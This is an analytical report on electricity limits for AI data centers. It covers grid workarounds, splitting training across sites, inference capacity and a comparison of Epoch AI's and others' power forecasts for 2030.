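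Running a data center on solar panels and batteries creates a less obvious safety problem, because ordinary circuit breakers may not detect a short circuit. During a short circuit, engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their normal current, which trips the breakers. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that allow only about 1.2 to 2 times the normal current. Extra equipment can solve this, but engineers have little experience of using it at the scale of a large data center. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar.

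### Using less at peak hours

Utilities build grids for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of the equipment stands idle for most of the year. A data center that can reduce its demand at those times could use the spare capacity without waiting for new power plants. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new load if that load cut its annual energy use by 0.25 percent, and 126 GW if it cut its use by 1 percent.

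Losing a quarter of a percent of a year's electricity at full power is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. In the estimate, the cuts total about 85 hours, so the data centers would give up roughly a quarter of their power during those hours. They would lose far less computing than they would by waiting a year for a connection, and backup batteries or generators could cover some of the missing power.

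But the 76 GW depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Grid operators have to be sure that data centers will cut their demand when asked, because failing to do so during a heat wave could cause blackouts. Data center operators have to be able to slow their computers at short notice. A site also needs a substation and a strong enough line to use the spare capacity at power plants. Epoch AI itself warns that the estimate may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this approach with anything close to 100 GW.

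The rules are also still unsettled. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large loads that don't bring matching new power plants, saying it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Texas has gone further. A site there that wants 150 megawatts can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT turn it down to, say, 100 when lines are overloaded, until the utility has built new lines. A site with its own generators can agree never to draw more than a fixed amount from the grid. Google has also agreed to reduce its demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee.

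Reducing power use for a few dozen hours a year is the cheapest of these workarounds. It probably won't free up anything close to 76 GW soon, because each grid operator has to write rules that its regulators and customers will accept.

### How long large sites take

An xAI affiliate bought the Mississippi site for Colossus 2's power plant in July 2025. The data center now has 946 megawatts of IT power, less than a year and a half after the purchase. Other large sites are slower. OpenAI's campus at Abilene had about 300 megawatts running in April 2026, a quarter of the planned total.

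Published building times for data centers depend on where the count starts. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land work has begun until the campus has 1 GW of facility power, which leaves out the search for land, the grid study and much of the permitting. Knuhtsen and colleagues count from the purchase of the land and say a data center can take more than four years. Both figures can be right for the same site, but the longer one is the better guide for a project that hasn't been announced yet.

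Even small projects run late. The cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who still call that very fast. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. Core Scientific, a data center operator, promised 250 megawatts by the end of 2025 but missed the date after permit problems, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200. None of these causes has much to do with the grid queue, so on-site power wouldn't have prevented the delays.

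Delays like these led to headlines in April 2026 that half of the US data centers due that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of these projects were announcements without financing or equipment. Over six months, they changed their own forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for the largest cloud companies' own data centers and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. They have an interest in defending that forecast, but Epoch AI finds that the largest sites have kept growing, with the record for IT power at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year.

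### China, the Gulf and Europe

China can build power plants faster than the US, but it has fewer and less efficient AI chips. More electricity would help China only if it had chips to use it. Some US companies, by contrast, have chips they can't run because they lack sites with enough power.

The Gulf states offer developers energy and money, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The region depends on imported chips, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt investment in AI there. Despite slow grid connections, the US had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its projects move faster than those in most other countries. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle.

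## Training across several sites and serving models from many

A developer who can't get several gigawatts in one place may still be able to get a few hundred megawatts in each of ten places. This helps more with running a finished model for users (inference) than with training one. During training, all the chips update one model together and exchange data every few seconds, so they work best side by side. Inference requests are nearly independent of each other, so a company can send each one to any site with spare power.

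### How developers split a training run

A model consists of numbers called parameters. At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, which is the set of changes to all the parameters that would help the model predict the text better.

Developers can divide training work in three ways. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which must exchange results many times a step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. It is the natural choice for distant sites because the groups exchange only their gradients, once a step. Each site calculates a gradient from its own share, the sites add their gradients, and all apply the same total, so the copies stay identical.

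The exchange takes roughly

delay + (parameters × bits per parameter) / bandwidth

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so the delay is small, but bandwidth is harder to get. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) calculates that a 10-gigabit business internet connection can send the gradient of a model with 560 million parameters in about a second. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, so sending its gradient over the same connection would take nearly an hour.

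Developers could exchange gradients less often by using larger batches. But above a critical batch size, adding text to each batch hardly improves the gradient, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a training run that would use 10 GW in the eastern United States. Its summary mentions a dozen sites, but the worked design has 23, each next to a gas power plant with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects them. In 100 days they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as the Grok 4 run, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI put the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens. The rest follows:

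- steps: 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion = 1.8 million
- time per step: 100 days / 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds
- gradient: 72 trillion × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits)
- exchange at 6 petabits a second: 0.19 + 0.024 = about 0.22 seconds

The exchange adds less than 5 percent to each step, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The delay would be shorter if the sites began sending gradients for some layers while still calculating others.

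Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches). Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with GB200 racks about $150 billion. Even if the network cost ten times the estimate, it would add less than 2 percent to the total.

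The power supply is the weaker part of the design. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, runs only when demand peaks, so it generates just 2 percent of what it could in a year. A data center would need power nearly all the time, and the grid would still need the plant at those peaks. Epoch AI says these plants probably couldn't supply so much, and uses them as a rough guide to where power might be available. Splitting the run does help with peaks, because if one site has to cut its power on a hot afternoon, the others can take a larger share of each batch. Losing an average site completely would slow the run by about 4 percent.

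### Exchanging gradients less often

Epoch AI's design exchanges gradients at every step. Developers can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then average the changes. If the 23 sites had only MAREA's bandwidth of 200 terabits a second, each exchange would take 5.8 seconds, and exchanging at every step would more than double the length of each step. Exchanging once every 50 steps would add only 2.4 percent to the training time.

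However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them may produce a worse model than exchanging at every step would. The developer then needs more computing to reach the same quality. Engineers can also compress the gradients. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts the transfer to a quarter but loses some accuracy.

Neither method makes ordinary home connections practical for a model this large. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one uncompressed exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take about 220 days. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year but was unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. Multi-site training is therefore a way around power limits mainly for companies that can afford dedicated fibre.

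### What companies have done so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. That distance is about a fifth of the length of Epoch AI's ring, and the model's gradient is about 210 times smaller than the one for the ring.

Microsoft plans a network that would let it train models across distant regions, including its multi-gigawatt Fairwater site in Wisconsin. In November 2025 it announced a second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, with dedicated fiber connecting the two. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft takes the method seriously, but it doesn't show how much splitting a large run across sites would slow it down. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that companies are turning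 to training across several data centers because the US lacks the energy for the largest single sites.

Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and split training runs across sites only when they had no better option. When a run is split, long links can fail, engineers have to coordinate schedules and saved copies of the model across many places, and developers need permits from more than one state. A single site can run any training method, including future ones that might need far more communication. Crusoe, a data center developer, says its planned 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

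At that size, a single site is hard for the grid to supply as well as slow to connect. The highest-capacity power corridors in the US carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt and leave them with lines nobody else needs. A 10-gigawatt customer would be much harder for them to replace than a 300-megawatt one.

### Reinforcement learning needs less from one site

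The 10-gigawatt design assumes the whole run is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI chose this as the hardest case. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts a task, such as repairing a program. A test or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, so the chips that do it don't have to exchange gradients. A remote site needs only a recent copy of the model, and it sends back text and scores. For a 2-trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers, the copy is 16 terabits, which takes 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If the site makes 100,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, it sends back about 20 gigabytes, which takes less than half a second over the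 same link. The site can keep working with a slightly old copy while the next one arrives.

The chips that update the model still have to synchronise, but there can be fewer of them. If making attempts took four fifths of the computing in a 5 GW project, the developer would need one 1 GW site for the updates and could spread the other 4 GW over any number of sites. The attempts still have to come from a fairly recent version of the model, because a model learns less from the behaviour of a much older version of itself. Transformer warns that the shift to reinforcement learning could make it harder for governments to track who is training leading models.

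### How AI companies divide their power

Companies rarely publish how they divide their electricity among training and other uses, but their spending on compute is a reasonable guide because most of it pays for chips that draw similar power whatever they are used for. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About $5 billion of that went to research and development. Epoch AI attributes only about 10 percent of the $5 billion to final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

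| Company and year | Research and development | Inference and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75%, including about 7% for final runs | about 25% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |

The 2025 figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures compare a reported $4.1 billion for training with $6.8 billion for all cloud computing, and the two reports may not count exactly the same costs. Final training runs also used less than half of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

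A company's final training run can shrink while its total compute grows. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes an educated guess that a leading company will eventually use about 20 percent of its compute for training runs, 35 percent for experiments and 20 percent for synthetic data.

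OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If half of it went to research and final training runs still took a tenth of that half, those runs would use an average of 95 MW over a year. Doing the same work in three months would take 380 MW. Only the final runs, and perhaps the largest experiments, would benefit much from having all their chips in one place. A limit on power at a single site can therefore limit a company's largest training run long before it limits the company's total compute.

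Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's final training runs probably accounted for around 1 percent of the world total.

### Serving users from wherever power is free

Distance matters little for most inference. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through fibre and back, while the leading models often take seconds to start answering. Delay matters more for voice calls and other fast exchanges.

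A site needs enough memory to hold the model it serves, but this sets only a low minimum size. A 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits, and a GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory. Even the 72-trillion-parameter model would fit in six racks, which draw about 0.8 megawatts. A small site can therefore run the same models as a large one, though for fewer users.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are harder to move between sites. Each agent builds up a working memory of everything it has read and done, called the KV cache. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of this data to slower memory or to drives. Keeping the cache avoids repeated work. If an agent has processed 50,000 tokens and receives 1,000 more, it has to process only the new ones if its cache is still available,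 but all 51,000 otherwise. An operator can start a new agent at any site, but should usually keep an existing one where its cache is.

### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The calculation combines chip sales with an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

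A simplified example shows how memory can matter more than arithmetic. Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, and each agent's cache takes 2 gigabytes. To produce one more token for every agent, the chip must read the whole model and all the caches.

| | H100 | Same arithmetic speed, 1.5 times the memory and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 120 GB |
| Left over after loading the model | 40 GB | 80 GB |
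| Agents at once | 20 | 40 |
| Time to read everything | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Tokens per second, all agents | about 830 | about 1,650 |

Output doubles even though the chip can't do any more FLOP per second. The multiplications for 20 agents take less than a millisecond, so the H100's arithmetic circuits are idle for most of each step. Developers can also get more from the same chips with better software or smaller models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

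A power forecast based on chip sales can predict electricity use correctly and still underestimate how much work the chips will do. A forecast based on expected use can predict the work correctly and overestimate the electricity. Suppose agent work grows 4.6-fold in a year and compute per watt rises by 40 percent. A forecaster who assumes that each task needs the same number of FLOP as before would expect power to grow 3.3-fold. If tasks need fewer FLOP, so that compute grows only 2.6-fold, power grows 1.9-fold.

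The 1.8-fold gain may not recur every year. It covers a single year and one kind of work, and over the longer term memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, now offers a more direct measure for anyone with limited electricity. The firm replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt of measured power while still responding fast enough.

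For now, companies will probably use any gain in efficiency to serve more requests. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

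## Testing the forecasts against measured growth

When supply catches up with that demand depends on how fast companies can add chips and the power to run them. Most public measurements of both come from Epoch AI, which also wrote or co-wrote several of the best-known forecasts for 2030. Outsiders therefore mostly have to check Epoch's forecasts against Epoch's own data.

### The measured record

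| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the largest site | since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| IT power at the largest site | since mid-2024 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Total compute of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Compute for training leading language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5 months |

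The record for compute at one site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The growth rate of 3.3x a year comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of only ten records, each an estimate. To test how much errors in the estimates could affect the rate, Epoch AI randomly changed the data 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. 90% of the results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

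Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's power by multiplying its number of chips by the server power per chip, when the type and number of chips are known. Otherwise, Epoch's analysts often infer power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They expect about 80 percent of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

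The database covered 26 percent of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and 44 percent by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The missing sites affect estimates of total compute more than estimates of the largest sites, because the analysts look for the largest sites first.

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in power gives 3.3 / 2.3 = 1.43, so compute per watt at the largest sites has grown about 43 percent a year. That is close to the 40 percent trend for leading chips, but the agreement is weak evidence because Epoch AI calculates most sites' compute from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners usually buy, so the chip trend is already in the data. Random errors also make the ratio imprecise. Compute growth could be anywhere from 2.3x to 5.1x, which would put the ratio anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2.

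Chip sales figures are a more independent measure because they come from manufacturers' financial reports. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total compute of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both can be true because additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. After such a surge, the total grows faster than the additions for a while, then settles towards the same rate. The choice of rate matters a great deal in a forecast, because over four years 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 119 and 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by 39.

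Growth in sales may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, so any slowdown may only reflect the transition between chip generations. Growth in shipments of Google's chips shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

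### What 30 gigawatts means

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its TDP, which gives about 12 GW, and then by 2.5 to account for everything else a data center needs. With a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the total would be closer to 25 GW.

The estimate also includes chips that were not yet in use. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million of 20 million H100-equivalents in operation, or 24 GW of the estimated 30 GW. If those chips' data centers drew 60–80 percent of their capacity on average, actual consumption was 14–19 GW.

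Forecasters who agree completely about the chips could therefore put AI's power use in late 2025 anywhere from 14 to 30 GW. The lower figures are the right ones to compare with annual electricity generation, and the higher ones are better for planning grid connections.

### A 15-month gap between records

Colossus 2 became the site with the most compute in about July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI had projected that no site would have much more than that until the second half of 2027. It projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million in October 2027, a QTS campus at Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. If the record instead grew 3.3x a year from July 2026, it would reach almost 5 million by October 2027.

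The gap looks smaller when measured from the fitted line. Colossus 2 was about two months ahead of it, and Hyperion would be about four months behind. The error in each past date is around three months either way, and future dates are less certain. If these sites open on time, the trend will have been delayed by a few months, but the growth rate will not have changed.

The June projections have held up so far. In November, New Carlisle had 820,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 had 1.1 million, both as projected. Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power, which would support about a million H100-equivalents, also as projected, at the ratio of compute to power in its earlier records. But those buildings were well advanced in June. The sites due in late 2027 have much more work left, and Epoch AI thinks such projects are more likely to run late than early.

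A shortage of power at individual sites could produce such a gap, and it has delayed some sites, including OpenAI's campus in New Mexico. However, newer chips account for more of the next jump in compute than extra power does. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 1,632 megawatts of IT power, 1.7 times as much as Colossus 2 has now, and 3.3 times the compute. That is about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 850 at Colossus 2. Hyperion could not reach that ratio with today's Blackwell chips, so its owner has to wait for Rubin or a similarly efficient chip.

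Ordinary scheduling also explains part of the gap. The June projections put six sites at between 0.7 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026. The largest site in June 2025 had 0.3 million. A record counts only the largest project, so it can stay unchanged for a year while the industry keeps opening slightly smaller sites.

The total is expected to keep growing. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Most of these campuses already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. The title gives 50 GW as the total that will open that year, but the text defends a forecast of 43 GW against an investor's guess of about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in its forecasts, but it would be hard to invent 24 GW of partly built campuses.

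Its forecast also agrees with the chip data. If the compute of chips sold each year grows 2.5-fold and compute per watt grows 1.4-fold, the power those chips need grows by a factor of 2.5 / 1.4 = 1.79 a year. Suppose total power has been growing at that rate too:

- end of 2025: 30 GW
- end of 2026: 30 × 1.79 = 54 GW
- end of 2027: 54 × 1.79 = 96 GW

That adds 42 GW in 2027, close to SemiAnalysis's 43 GW. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since some new data centers will hold ordinary servers, but their agreement makes the higher forecast look more plausible than the investor's guess.

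Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues add that the shortage could move from data centers to chips. Outsiders would be able to see the change because finished buildings would stand partly empty, whereas a power shortage leaves chips in warehouses until there are buildings to house them.

### The 2024 forecast of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably become a constraint before chips, training data or communication delays. The forecast covered what developers could do if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and did not predict whether they would.

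The calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s:

- power for Llama 3.1: 16,000 × 1,700 watts = 27 MW
- increase in compute: 2 × 10^29 / 4 × 10^25 = 5,000
- reduction in power per FLOP: 4 (better chips) × 2 (8-bit numbers) × 3 (longer runs) = 24
- power in 2030: 27 MW × 5,000 / 24 = 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6

The third factor doesn't save energy, because a run that lasts three times as long needs a third of the power but uses the same number of kilowatt-hours. The run would use about 29 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), or 625 times as much as Llama 3.1's training run.

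Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. It now estimates growth of 5x a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4x to 6x, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2025, Grok 4 used about three times the compute implied by fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1. The same trend reaches 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and no publicly known run has been that large. If the largest run is still the size of Grok 4's, meeting the forecast for the end of 2030 would require another 400-fold increase, or 4.5x a year.

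Epoch AI's assumption about better chips was too cautious. Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin example implies a sixfold gain in energy efficiency over H100 sites, or about fourfold if every GPU draws its maximum power, not counting the switch to shorter number formats. Based on Nvidia's specifications, developers can buy the improvement Epoch AI expected by 2030 about four years early.

Developers have adopted training with shorter, 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI expected. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using them for most of the calculations in training its V3 model. Training with 4-bit numbers could save another factor of 2.

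**Longer runs.** Tripling Llama 3.1's 72 days gives 216 days, or about seven months. In its discussion of chip supply, the same study expects runs to stay under six months unless hardware or software progress slows. A developer who trains for seven months can't easily use better methods that appear in the meantime, so fast progress favours short runs. The length makes a large difference to the power:

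| Length of run | With the forecast's chips and 8-bit numbers | With 4-bit numbers as well |
|---|---|---|
| 72 days | 17 GW | 8.5 GW |
| 100 days | 12 GW | 6.1 GW |
| 180 days | 6.8 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 216 days | 5.7 GW | 2.8 GW |

A 100-day run at 4 bits would therefore need about as much power as originally forecast. All these figures assume that chips achieve about 41 percent of their theoretical speed, as those used to train Llama 3.1 did. At 30 percent, the 5.7 GW figure would rise to 7.7 GW.

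Epoch AI also estimated how much power would be available. It expected US data center capacity to grow 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with AI using 30 GW and other uses taking 60 GW. The largest company might control a third of the AI power and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, or about 8 GW.

The estimate for total AI power was far too low. Chips sold worldwide already needed 30 GW by the end of 2025. If three quarters of them were in the United States, the country had about 22 GW of AI capacity then and probably passed 30 GW during 2026, four years earlier than forecast. But companies put a much smaller share of their power into one run than Epoch AI allowed for. Based on 2025 figures, a three-month final training run would use about 20 percent of OpenAI's capacity, not 80 percent. These errors have opposite effects on the forecast for a single run,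 and 6–8 GW in 2030 is still feasible, though it would be a smaller share of a much larger total.

### Why leading models don't need the largest sites

Figures from Anthropic suggest that training runs have grown more slowly since Grok 4 because of better algorithms rather than a power limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

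The figure apparently covers all of training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes a clarification that it includes reinforcement learning. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the word "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more.

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs very little power by current standards. A 1 GW site full of GB200s could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 20 megawatts over the same period. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, which has 50 times that much power. On H100s, the run would take about 17,000 GPUs for 100 days and cost $96 million at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could easily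 have powered and paid for much larger runs of most of these models.

Anthropic evidently had better uses for the compute, such as experiments, data generation and serving customers. Power might still have mattered indirectly. A larger model usually needs more compute for every token it produces, so a company that can't get enough power for inference has a reason to keep its models small, which also keeps training runs small. Nothing Anthropic has published shows how much this mattered.

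凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said compute was a poorer guide to the speed of AI progress than outsiders expected. He said progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more research on algorithms. He also said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Companies rarely publish such figures, so the trend of 5x a year depends partly on outside estimates, and it may be too high if outsiders have also overestimated the compute behind other companies' models.

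### Other forecasts for 2030

| Forecast | What it covers | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP | about 6 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | The largest AI supercomputer | 9 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | The largest training run | 4–16 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, 2026 | All US data centers, average draw | 74 GW (59–96) |

The 9 GW forecast extends a trend from 2019 to 2025, when the power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, according to Epoch AI. If the forecast is for mid-2030, halving it for each earlier year gives 0.7 GW for November 2026 and 2.1 GW for spring 2028. The largest sites exceed these figures. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power comes to about 1.2 GW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, would need 2.7 GW in spring 2028.

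However, at 2.7 GW, Fairwater Wisconsin would be well below the more recent trend. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present 1.2 GW, it would reach 4.3 GW in about a year and a half. Growth to 2.7 GW over that period is 1.7x a year, compared with 2.3x for the trend. The database includes only sites where construction has started, so a company could still build a larger site by then, but it would have to start soon because even fast projects take over a year.

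EPRI's range of 4–16 GW includes the other two forecasts for single systems. It assumes that training runs keep growing at roughly their past rate. A company that kept training at 10^26 FLOP would need less power per run each year, so the range applies to ambitious developers rather than typical ones.

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in June 2026 that all US data centers would use 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843), up from 192 TWh in 2024. The central estimate implies growth of 22 percent a year and equals about 15 percent of the electricity the US generated in 2023. The model leaves out grid limits, so it estimates what the equipment would use if utilities could supply the power and is not evidence that they will.

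The 22 percent annual growth rate also averages faster growth in AI equipment with slower growth in other equipment. If AI equipment used 40 of the 192 TWh in 2024 and everything else grows 8 percent a year, the low end of the forecasts that Epoch AI collected, other equipment would use 241 TWh in 2030. AI equipment would use 408 TWh, ten times as much as in 2024. Its electricity use would therefore grow 47 percent a year, more than twice the overall rate.

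A forecast of even slower growth appeared in November. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that projects $4 trillion in spending and lists 93 large sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Doubling in four years is 19 percent growth a year. If AI's total capacity grew at that rate, the 2027 construction that SemiAnalysis tracks would supply nearly all of the four-year increase. The rate would fit the electricity use of all data centers much better.

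### Earlier forecasts that went wrong

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid could be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. They estimated that the internet already used 8 percent of the country's electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that this estimate was roughly eight times too high, mainly because Huber and Mills had assumed that computers and network equipment used far more power than they did. By 2010 data centers used around 2 percent of US electricity.

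A more careful forecast was also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centers would use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. Companies had bought fewer servers than expected, run several virtual servers on each machine and greatly improved their cooling.

Huber and Mills's mistake would be hard to repeat on the same scale. Analysts now know roughly how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and each chip's rated power, and a 1.4-fold error is much less serious than an eightfold one. The 2007 mistake is more relevant because it came from extending a trend without allowing for unexpected savings. But AI data centers have less waste left to cut than ordinary ones did in 2007, because their cooling overhead is already low and few owners willingly leave expensive GPUs idle.

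These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts of runaway electricity use, but Epoch AI's forecast of 30 GW for US AI data centers was too low. It relied on growth rates that utilities and independent analysts predicted in 2024, and the industry ordered far more equipment than they expected.

### Three cases for the next four years

If compute per watt improves 1.4x a year, compute growth depends on how fast companies add power. The fast case assumes that power grows 2.3x a year, the recent trend for the largest site. The slow case uses 1.22x, Berkeley Lab's central forecast for all US data centers, and the middle case uses 1.5x. The totals start from the estimate of 54 GW for the end of 2026.

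| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in power per year | 2.3x | 1.5x | 1.22x |
| Growth in compute per year | 3.2x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| Doubling time of compute | 7 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| Compute after four years | 107x | 19x | 9x |
| The same, if compute per watt grows 1.28x a year | 75x | 14x | 6x |
| Total AI power at the end of 2030 | 1,500 GW | 270 GW | 120 GW |
| IT power of the largest site | 29 GW | 5.2 GW | 2.3 GW |

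The assumed growth rate of power affects the compute forecast much more than the assumed trend in chip efficiency does. Moving from the fast power case to the middle one cuts compute in 2030 by more than 80 percent, while using the lower efficiency trend cuts it by about 30 percent.

The industry can't sustain the fast case for four years. It would need more power than the roughly 1,200 GW that all US power plants can produce, and the data centers would cost over $40 trillion at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Even SemiAnalysis's 50 GW of new capacity in 2027 would raise the total only 1.9-fold. A single company could grow this fast for longer by taking a larger share of the market, but its largest site would need four times the output of the biggest US power plant.

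For the middle case, the industry would have to add about 55 GW a year. SemiAnalysis expects close to that in 2027, so companies could get there without building any faster after that year. If they added 50 GW every year from 2027, the total would reach 254 GW in 2030. Annual growth would slow steadily from 1.9x in 2027 to about 1.25x in 2030, which the average growth rate would not show.

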